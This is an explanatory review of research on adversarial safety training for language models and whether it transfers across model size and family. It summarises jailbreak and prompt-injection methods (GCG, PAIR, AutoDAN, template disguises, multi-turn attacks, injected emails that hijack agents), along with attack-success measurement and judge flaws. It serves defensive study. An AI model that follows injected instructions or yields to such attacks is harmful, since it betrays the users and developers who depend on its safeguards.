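# Does adversarial safety training transfer across model scale and architecture?

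## What is adversarial safety training, and what could transfer?

Adversarial safety training is a way to make a language model harder to misuse. Developers build inputs that make the model fail, pair each one with the response the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. Researchers developed most published methods on open models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts). The systems whose misuse would do the most damage are far larger, and their developers train them differently. Whether the methods carry over from small models to large ones has no single answer, partly because "the methods" refers to several different things.

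### Language models and two ways to attack them

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. For a prompt x and a response y, the model multiplies together its probabilities for each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write this as

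$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights. To write an answer, the program draws a token, appends it and repeats. The draws usually involve chance, so one prompt can yield a refusal now and an answer a minute later.

Pretraining sets a model's weights by training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. Much of that text is objectionable, as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out, and a model that has only been pretrained will continue a dangerous text as readily as a harmless one. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A refusal is typically a short apology and a statement that the model cannot help, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against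 Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls a refusal message. Post-training makes that message a likely response to harmful requests, but it does not necessarily remove the dangerous knowledge the model learned in pretraining.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give the user help its developers trained it to refuse. For example, if a school trains its homework assistant never to write a pupil's essay, a prompt that gets it to write the essay anyway is a jailbreak. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, an office worker might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell the assistant to write in rhyme. The injection has worked if the assistant writes the summary in rhyme.

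Writing verse is harmless, but an instruction injected the same way could make an assistant forward private email to a stranger. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to current models' failure to cleanly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. They add that a model that always refuses to produce harmful content could still obey an injected instruction, because forwarding an email is an ordinary request. Training against jailbreaks therefore does not automatically protect against injections.

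### Training against the worst input

The idea is older than chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied image classifiers that tiny changes to a picture could fool, and stated the defender's task as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation represents the trainer, who chooses weights that keep the average loss low under those worst-case changes. If the loss is close to zero under the worst allowed change, no allowed attack works. This is a stronger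 guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks, but it holds only inside S, and only if the inner search finds something close to the worst case.

Both conditions are harder to meet with text. For a picture, S can be defined by a limit on how much any pixel changes. Language has no obvious equivalent, and *MixAT* (2025) lists several candidates: rewordings of the request, any string of a fixed number of tokens added to it, or small shifts in the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. A model can become very good on one of these sets and stay weak on another. Hu and colleagues observe that models trained to withstand elaborately optimised strings may still fail against a plain rewording or a translation. They attribute this more to training data that covers too little of what people naturally write than to the strength of the attack used in training.

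The loss changes as well. A classifier has one right label, whereas a safety trainer wants a refusal to become likely and a harmful answer to become unlikely. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, use a loss with one term for each. For an attacked prompt x′ it is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x') + \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x')$$

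One version of their method adds a third term, computed on ordinary conversations, that rewards normal helpfulness. Without a term like this, the easiest solution is to refuse everything. A milder form of that failure is over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. The attack in this version also differs slightly from the standard formula. It searches for the input that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, rather than the input that maximises the whole loss.

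In practice the formula becomes a loop. One round goes like this:

1. Take a sample of harmful requests and attack the model as it now stands.
2. Pair each successful attack with the response the model should have given, and add the pair to a pool.
3. Train the model on a mixture drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.
4. Go back to the start with the updated model.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, for instance, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) add 200 newly attacked examples to the pool in every round. Using new attacks makes the loop approximate the min-max problem, because an attack that beat last round's model may not work on the current one. Offline adversarial training instead uses a stored set of attacks, possibly made against another model, and doesn't generate new ones as the model changes.

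Developers are tempted to drop the attack step from adversarial training because it takes the most compute. In an image, an attacker can change each pixel slightly, and the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) shows how. In text, the attacker has to choose among whole tokens, and ten free positions with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allow 10^50 different strings. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements and then tests them. Xhonneux and colleagues report that a single GCG attack still takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, and a training run needs many attacks.

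They get around this by attacking the token vectors directly, where small changes are possible again. R2D2, an earlier recipe that trained against GCG, needed about 128 times as much compute for each attack and 299 times as much for the whole training. *MixAT* points out that most of the shifted vectors match no text that anyone could type, so the method works only if resistance to them extends to real text. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it did on small models, against several text attacks.

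### Attack success rate, and why one model can have two

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). If a test contains 200 harmful requests, the attacker gets one attempt at each, and the model complies with 10, the ASR is 5%.

Allow more attempts and the number climbs, though the model is the same. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

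$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes roughly 60% over 90 attempts. They also gave Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any attack. In their main test, one of their judges, a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was, had counted no successes for plain requests to this model. With 100 answers per request, the same judge counted at least one success for half of the requests.

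The judge matters just as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that changes only the language of the request, and measured an ASR of 96.0% with a judge that looked for stock refusal phrases but 2.7% with the language-model judge. Many of the apparent successes were false. In a check of 50 responses from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each estimates it properly. This rule matters for transfer because much of the evidence compares ASRs for small and large models, often from different laboratories with different judges and numbers of attempts.

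The largest gaps come from the choice between static and adaptive attacks. Suppose the model with an ASR of 5% was tested with a static attack, using 200 inputs that had succeeded against last year's models, and the developer had trained it on similar material. An adaptive attacker would start afresh on the same model, with its weights unchanged, and repeatedly try variants, keeping those whose outputs came closer to success. That attacker might get through on 180 of the 200 requests, an ASR of 90%.

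Real cases are similar. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported ASRs near zero. Its attacks reached ASRs above 90% against most of them. One of the defences was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its ASR was 2% on the stored attacks of a public benchmark and 96% under an adaptive search in the same setting. The search needed no gradients, so an adaptive attacker does not have to have white-box access, which means being able to read the weights and compute gradients. A black-box attacker can adapt using only the model's outputs.

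Google's Gemini, a frontier model, shows the same pattern. When Shi and colleagues reused injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. But a new search against Gemini 2.5 found an injection that worked 94.6% of the time in a calendar task. The two tests used different tasks, so adapting the attack to Gemini 2.5 may not explain the whole gap. Still, Shi and colleagues explicitly say that testing only the old injections would have misled them about the new model's robustness.

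### Four things that might carry over

A claim that adversarial training "transfers" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The training recipe may transfer. A researcher reruns the full procedure (attack, data, loss and settings) on a new model, generating new attacks as training requires. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They did not keep every setting the same, allowing larger shifts in the token vectors for the two smallest models than for the three with 7 billion parameters.

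The stored attack data may also transfer. In that case, developers could run the compute-intensive search for attacks once, on a small model, and train a larger model on the results. But inputs that defeat the small model may be easy for the larger one, so training on them may help little. Nasr and colleagues warn that in computer vision, training on a fixed set of precomputed attacks failed against adaptive attackers, and only attacks optimised inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness.

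The attacks themselves may transfer. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an input that works on one model, the source, and uses it unchanged on another, the target. Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of input. The first exploits quirks of a single model and mostly fails on others. The second naturally precedes harmful answers in human text, and it tends to work across models because developers pretrain on much the same text.

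Finally, a trend may carry over. A researcher measures robustness at several model sizes, fits a curve and uses it to predict robustness at an untested size. Only the expectation that the curve continues is transferred between models.

These kinds of transfer can occur separately. A training recipe could work on every model anyone tries, even if the attacks it produces are useless against any model other than the one they came from. A trend could also hold across one developer's models but fail on another's.

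That last possibility depends on how the two models differ. People usually mean a difference in size, which is also the easiest to study in isolation because a model family offers several sizes of one design. Pythia, a family built for research, has ten models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same public dataset.

Architecture is the layout of the computation, such as how many layers a model has and whether every part of the network runs for every token. Moving to another developer's model family usually changes the pretraining data and vocabulary as well as the architecture. Pythia's models saw about 300 billion tokens in pretraining, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models saw 18 trillion, so a difference in robustness between the two families could have many causes.

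Models can differ in post-training alone. For example, different teams made Zephyr-7B and the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B by post-training the same pretrained model. A small open model and a frontier model normally differ in size, family and post-training, so when a result doesn't transfer between them, the failure alone doesn't show which of the three differences caused it.

### Why researchers use small models, and what weakness can hide

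The first reason to work on small models is cost. Xhonneux and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, stored the model at reduced precision and tested on 40 harmful requests, but their experiments still took at least 1,904 GPU hours. Howe and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters in a model family that goes up to 72 billion because of compute limits.

Access is the other constraint, because white-box attacks and an outsider's full control over training both require the weights, which developers of closed frontier models don't release. Filters around these models also make it harder to tell what the model itself would have done. Developers can change or retire a closed model, whereas downloaded weights stay fixed, so another laboratory can repeat the experiment on the same model.

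Small models can look safe because they are too weak to carry out a harmful task. More computing time would not fix this capability confound. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested early-2025 agents, models that click and type on a user's behalf, on web pages with planted injections. The agents began to follow the attacker's instruction in 16 to 86% of cases, depending on the agent and the test conditions, but finished the attacker's task in only 0 to 17%. Judged only by finished tasks, the agents would seem fairly secure even though they were easily hijacked. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". The protection fades as agents become more capable, even if their resistance to injections stays the same.

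Other measurements show the same pattern. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), the models that produced better plans, articles and code also had higher ASRs. Complicated jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to a range of Claude models and gave them science questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. A judge that counts only useful answers as successful attacks would therefore overstate the weaker model's robustness.

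The confound can also distort a comparison at a single size. If adversarial training damages a model's general ability, its ASR may drop for that reason alone, so a careful study also reports ordinary benchmark scores. Incapacity sometimes raises the ASR instead, because a poor spam filter, for example, misclassifies plenty of email that nobody has tampered with. Howe and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only on examples that the model handled correctly beforehand. For agents, *WASP* addresses the confound by reporting how often the agent is diverted separately from how often it completes the attacker's goal. The first rate better indicates what a more capable model with the same weakness would do.

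## Are larger models harder to attack without adversarial training?

Suppose a developer gives the same adversarial training to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, and the larger one ends up harder to attack. The training may have worked better on the larger model, or that model may have been harder to attack from the start. To find out which, researchers need to know how size alone affects a model's resistance to attack. All but one of the models discussed here serve as a baseline for this, and most had only ordinary post-training.

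Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) ran an early manual test, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attempts. A separate model scored the harmlessness of the worst reply in each conversation. By that score, larger models were harder to attack among those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Plain language models and models with either of two simpler safety measures showed no trend with size.

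The crowdworkers also rated their own success, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. One reason for the mismatch may be that Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximise the scoring model's rating, so their good scores were partly a result of that training. But the human ratings were also unreliable, because when reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, Ganguli and colleagues found only poor to fair agreement on which attacks had succeeded.

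Howe and colleagues later tested classifiers, such as spam filters, and found that without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. But giving the attacker more compute predictably raised the attack success rate.

### What a successful attack costs

An ASR measured after a fixed number of attempts treats every attempt as equally expensive. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count the arithmetic operations an attack uses instead. Their main measure is the average compute per request that an attacker has spent by the time the attack has worked on half of the test requests:

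$$C_{50\%} = \bar{C}(\lambda^{*}), \qquad \lambda^{*} = \text{the smallest } \lambda \text{ with } \hat{R}(\lambda) \ge 0.5$$

Here λ is the number of queries the attacker may make for each request, R̂(λ) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within that many queries, and C̄(λ) is the average compute used by then. The attacker stops after the first success on a request, so easy requests add little to the average. If the attack never succeeds on half of the requests, the compute required counts as infinite.

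Ehghaghi and colleagues applied this to three sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same post-training method. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and allowed ten queries for each. One attack was GCG, which requires access to the model's weights. Another was PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request based on the target's answers. The attack that used the least compute was a template attack, which inserts the request into a randomly chosen prewritten prompt that disguises it, and doesn't adapt after failed attempts. The table gives the compute used in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

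| Parameters | GCG: compute to 50% | Templates: compute to 50% | GCG: ASR | PAIR: ASR | Templates: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of that increase is simply the price of running a bigger model. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters takes about 2NL operations, so a model with 14 times the parameters makes each query about 14 times as expensive, however easily it gives in. Dividing this out leaves

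$$\frac{399.7 / 20.0}{7 / 0.5} \approx \frac{20}{14} \approx 1.4$$

By this estimate, the attacker needed about 1.4 times as many queries, and all of the increase appears between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. From 3 to 7 billion, the number of operations and the parameter count both rose 2.3-fold.

The estimate is rough because the totals include the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that grades every answer and uses about the same compute for every target. The judge's share is unclear because the published formula and average text lengths imply about 32 TFLOPs per grading, but the whole template attack on the smallest model used only 8.2. If one grading used close to 8.2 TFLOPs, less of the GCG compute grew with the target, and the remaining factor would be about 2.3 instead of 1.4, which is still far below 20.

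Grading costs probably also explain why the template attack became only 2.8 times as expensive over the same range. If running the target had accounted for most of the cost, the total would have risen about 14-fold even with the same number of queries. The contrast between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases, which Ehghaghi and colleagues emphasise, is therefore a poor guide to which attack larger models resist better.

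The ASRs give a fairer comparison, because every attack had the same ten queries at every size. GCG's success fell by 26 percentage points, while templates still worked on 94% of requests and PAIR on 97%. Results were similar on a second benchmark, which shares some requests with HarmBench: GCG fell from 98% to 67%, and templates still reached 93% on the largest model. So size gave some protection against an attack that takes a lot of compute, but an attacker could switch to one that takes little compute and worked almost as well on larger models as on smaller ones.

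### Post-training can matter more than size

The same measurements on Tulu 3 show how much a model can change at a fixed size. Tulu 3 is a set of open 8-billion-parameter models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and its developers released a version from each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is correct, as with solutions to maths problems.

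| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG: ASR | PAIR: ASR | Templates: ASR | Templates: compute to 50% (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| After DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| After verifiable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the model much of its resistance, and the later stages removed a good part of it. Between the second and fourth rows, the template attack's ASR rose by 40 percentage points and its cost halved. Since all four versions have the same number of parameters, a difference in the cost per query can't explain the drop. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding only checkable answers made refusals a lower priority, but they didn't test either explanation.

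A much larger survey found a similar effect of DPO. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 open models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Models that had only supervised fine-tuning were usually more robust than versions that also had DPO. For example, the average ASR against MiniCPM-2B was 41.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 60.5% with DPO added. Average ASRs also varied from 26% to 59% across seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters.

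Even training aimed at safety can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks while protecting it against others. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B trained further by its developers with reinforcement learning on hostile prompts in ordinary language, which makes it the exception to the baseline. PAIR, which also writes in ordinary language, succeeded on 98% of requests against the original model and 75% against the safety-trained one. The ASR for templates hardly changed, going from 86% to 83%. But GCG's ASR rose from 36% to 67%, and it also rose on the second benchmark.

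Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training prompts and the odd strings that GCG produces. That could explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why the model got worse. The protection also varied by subject. The template attack needed about five times as much compute to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests.

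Differences like these can matter more than size. GCG succeeded about half as often against the original Qwen3-4B as against the larger Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the two models belong to different generations.

### Why strings and fluent attacks may scale in opposite directions

Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between size and average ASR across all 59 models. The rank correlation was +0.11, where +1 would mean that every larger model was more vulnerable and −1 that every larger model was safer. However, larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two of the attacks, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, with correlations of +0.44 and +0.50. In both attacks, the attacker can see the model's output probabilities but not its weights, and builds on jailbreak text written in ordinary language. In the SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN's ASR was 0% at 135 million parameters, about 34% at 360 million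 and 61% at 1.7 billion.

The smallest models resisted some complicated attacks without being better at refusing harmful requests. MobiLlama-0.5B complied with 53% of harmful requests made plainly, but an attack that leads up to the same requests over several messages succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspected that such models lost track of what the attacker wanted. When they had another model rate the relevance of the answers, the families that seemed most resistant to complicated attacks scored lowest. The capability confound applies here too, because the attack itself is too difficult for these models to understand.

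A simple way to describe the pattern is to split the ASR into two parts:

$$\text{ASR} \approx u \times c$$

Here u is the chance that the model can follow the disguised request well enough to give a relevant answer, and c is the chance that it then complies instead of refusing. A larger model usually has a higher u. If its safety training also works better, it has a lower c. For example, if a small model has u = 0.2 and c = 0.8 and a large one has u = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the ASR rises from 16% for the small model to 45% for the large one, even though the large model refuses more of the requests it can follow. With a plain request, u is close to 1 for both models, so the ASR falls from about 80% to about 50%.

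An attack that appends a gibberish string behaves more like the plain request, because the harmful question is still in ordinary words. The model has nothing to decipher, so a more capable model helps the attacker little. More pretraining may even make odd strings less disruptive. Wang and colleagues found that models pretrained on more text were less vulnerable to plain requests (a correlation of −0.49) and to PEZ, another attack that uses gradients to build a string (−0.52). They found no such benefit against SimpleAdaptive or the attack spread over several messages.

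Within the StableLM family, the larger of two chat models was harder to attack with some methods and easier with others. From 1.6 to 12 billion parameters, the ASR fell from 76% to 19% for plain requests, from 68% to 29% for PEZ, and from 69% to 59% for GCG. It rose from 66% to 86% for AutoDAN and from 80% to 94% for SimpleAdaptive. Fluency alone doesn't determine whether the ASR rises with scale, because PAIR also writes fluent prompts and its ASR fell slightly, from 84% to 76%. PAIR's rewordings may be simple enough that even the small model could follow them, which would leave u with little room to grow.

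If this account is right, vulnerability to a fluent attack should rise with size only until models can follow the attack, then fall as their refusals improve. AutoDAN's results on Qwen3 roughly fit this pattern, with an ASR of 49% at 0.6 billion parameters, 70% at 1.7 billion, 49% at 4 billion and 10% at 14 billion. But SimpleAdaptive's ASR climbed across the same four models, from 41% to 60%, 70% and 96%. One model family and 70 test questions are too few to establish which pattern is more typical. Still, these results are a reason not to extend the upward trend among very small models to frontier models, which can already follow almost any disguise.

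### How the judge changes the ranking

All of these ASRs depend on an automatic judge, and changing the judge can change how the models rank. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave the same 250 hostile prompts to seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and graded the answers with two judges. A phrase-matching judge counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. A language-model judge sorted the answers by content, and for the main result, Niloy and Rahaman counted both partly and fully harmful answers as successes.

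| Model | Phrase matching | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks like the most vulnerable model in the first column and one of the two safest in the second. Much of the difference arose because the list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so the judge missed refusals such as "I can't" when they were written with curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 responses counted as successful attacks were refusals of this kind, including 49 from Llama-3.1-8B.

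The apparent effect of size also depends on whether partly harmful answers are counted. With them included, Niloy and Rahaman report a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, which suggests that larger models are safer. With only seven models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.12). The same calculation on only the fully harmful answers gives about +0.32, which suggests the opposite. This would fit with larger models giving more usable answers when they do comply, but the counts are tiny, since 0.4% of 250 prompts is a single answer.

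The language-model judge also has problems. It was Phi-4-14B, one of the seven models under test, and it received only the first 500 characters of each answer. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked it systematically against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge had reported.

More established judges don't always agree with people either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, gave under attack. It then compared four automatic judges with those labels on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges scored only slightly higher. One of them, the HarmBench classifier that Wang and colleagues used for their survey, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers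 to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These were hard cases because the labellers received only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This mostly excluded obvious refusals, which judges usually get right, so a judge would be more accurate on the full set of a model's answers. Uneven errors are a more serious problem for comparing sizes. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade, so a difference in ASR between a small and a large model may partly be due to a difference in the judge's accuracy.

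False alarms matter more when an attacker can retry, because an attacker who gets ten attempts and stops at the first answer the judge flags gives the judge up to ten chances to flag one wrongly. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The ASRs in *Risk Under Pressure* also come from attacks that stop at the first flagged answer, so false alarms may have raised them. This is a particular concern for the rates near 100%, where a real difference between model sizes would be hard to see.

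### A test without a judge

Reward models allow a comparison that avoids this problem. A reward model scores the quality of each answer, and developers use the scores to guide a language model's post-training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models by editing a bad answer until it scored higher than a good one, so anyone can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing the two scores. They tested three Skywork reward models that, as far as they knew, had no adversarial training.

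| Attack on the reward model | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling characters and words | 86.0% | 57.3% | 84.0% |
| Swapping tokens, guided by gradients | 86.3% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| Swapping in words that fit the context | 95.0% | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the hardest to attack in the first three rows, and the largest was about as easy to attack as the smallest. The last row uses a different test, in which the attacker adds an irrelevant sentence to a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up. This attack succeeded more often on larger models but was rarely successful on any of them. The models again differed in more than size, because the 8-billion-parameter model started from Llama 3.1 and the two smaller ones from Llama 3.2.

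Tamber and colleagues also show that a longer search can make an attack much more successful. Against a text-search model without adversarial training, the scrambling attack succeeded 72% of the time with a short search and 99.7% with a longer one. The GCG attack on Qwen2.5 ran for only ten steps, far fewer than a full attack normally takes. Its 73% success rate on the 7-billion-parameter model may therefore mean that the larger model takes longer to break, and a longer search could close much of the gap.

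## Does adversarial training work better on larger models?

To separate the effect of training from the effect of size, researchers have to put several sizes of one model family through the same procedure and measure each model before and after. In the main experiment of this kind, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained all ten sizes of Pythia and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

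Most of their work concerns classifiers. They took Pythia models and replaced the layer that chooses the next token with one that chooses between two labels. The resulting models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They then trained each model on 20,000 ordinary examples of a task. The six tasks were recognising spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, picking the more helpful of two assistant conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer.

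Classifiers are well suited to studying the effect of model size because their labels are either right or wrong, so scoring them doesn't require a judge. Even very small models can do most of these tasks, so differences in capability are only a small confound. The smallest Pythia model classified 98% of emails correctly, and the largest classified 99%. Comparing assistant conversations was much harder, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either version of the task.

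All three attacks in the study add a short string to the text. RandomToken tries random strings and only needs to see whether the label changes. BEAST also works without the weights, but uses the model's output probabilities to build its string. GCG, the strongest of the three, uses the weights.

### The starting point

Before adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

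Howe and colleagues also attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with harmful questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The attack success rate fell with every step up in size. They attribute this to the models' existing safety training, which larger models may learn from more readily. They did not adversarially train these models, so the test only adds evidence about how size affects robustness before adversarial training.

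In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a preliminary report on the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) built classifiers from copies of the same Pythia model saved at slightly different points near the end of pretraining. The classifiers differed considerably in robustness. This variation could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. That is a reason to distrust small differences between sizes, since a study with one trained model per size can show a trend that would disappear in another run.

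### Fewer examples, more compute

In each round of adversarial training, the model trained on 1,000 examples. Up to 800 came from the growing pool of attacked examples, with a preference for recent attacks and those that had worked best, and the rest were clean. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose.

Adversarial training made models of every size more resistant to attack. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for all model sizes. The models also stayed resistant to a GCG search twice as long as the longest one used in training.

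Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given ASR, partly because they often started with a lower one. Howe and colleagues found that models within a family improved at similar rates, so a large model that started ahead kept its lead but didn't extend it. They plot ASR during training on a log-odds scale, so models that improve at similar rates can have different drops in percentage points. A fall from 50% to 10% is the same size on this scale as a fall from 20% to 2.7%, because both divide the odds of a successful attack by nine, but the first is more than twice as large in percentage points.

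If a 70-billion-parameter model is harder to attack than a 7-billion-parameter one after the same training, the most likely explanation on this evidence is that it was already harder to attack before the training.

Larger models need fewer examples but not less compute overall, because the compute needed to attack and train a model on each example grows in proportion to its size. A model ten times larger would have to reach the target with a tenth of the examples to use the same amount of compute.

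Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how far short of this larger models fall, using the data that Howe and colleagues had released for eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the analysis publicly before looking at the outcomes. The target was a GCG success rate of at most 10% on the spam task, with accuracy on clean emails within two points of its starting value. For a model with N parameters, the fitted relations were

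$$\text{examples needed} \propto N^{-0.42}, \qquad \text{compute needed} \propto N^{0.60}$$

A model with ten times as many parameters needs about 38% as many examples but four times as much compute. The two fitted exponents are consistent. If compute per example grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and the number of examples falls as N^−0.42, then total compute should grow as N^0.58, close to the fitted 0.60. The compute exponents for the film-review, password and word-length tasks were lower, between 0.35 and 0.49.

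Larger models have a clear advantage when people write the attacks by hand, because examples are then the limiting resource. But a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute for adversarial training gains more robustness with a small model. A developer who is going to pretrain a large model anyway may care more about how much compute adversarial training adds relative to pretraining. In Canale's analysis, that fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

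The training schedule complicates all of these comparisons. To use similar amounts of compute at each size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model for 60 rounds and the largest for only five. They also lengthened the GCG search gradually from the first round to the last, so in round five the largest model trained against the full-length search, while the smallest trained against one about a fifth as long. The small model may have been slower partly because it trained on weaker attacks for longer.

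Canale suspects that this makes the compute exponent too low. The four smallest models all had 60 rounds, and the exponent for them alone was 0.25. But with so few sizes, the 95% interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the suspicion.

The preliminary report is somewhat reassuring, because Howe and colleagues gave Pythia models of every size, up to 1 billion parameters, the same ten rounds of adversarial training, and the larger ones still learned faster. When they extended those runs to 30 rounds, models of different sizes seemed to level off at different attack success rates, as if small models could not become as robust. They warned that small models might just need more rounds, and the later experiment supported this.

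### Attacks the models had not trained on

A developer can't train against every attack, so it matters whether larger models get more general protection from the same training. Howe and colleagues tested this by changing the attack method and by changing where the attacker could insert the string.

Adversarial training with GCG attacks also protected models of every size against BEAST attacks. This protection was roughly proportional to the protection against GCG, and larger models got no extra benefit. This was an easy test of transfer, because BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG and places its adversarial string in the same position.

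Moving the string made more difference. In training, it always came at the end of the text. When the attacker could insert it slightly earlier, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The model size needed to stay protected depends on the task. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters resisted attacks at the new position when classifying spam, but not when judging which conversation was more harmless.

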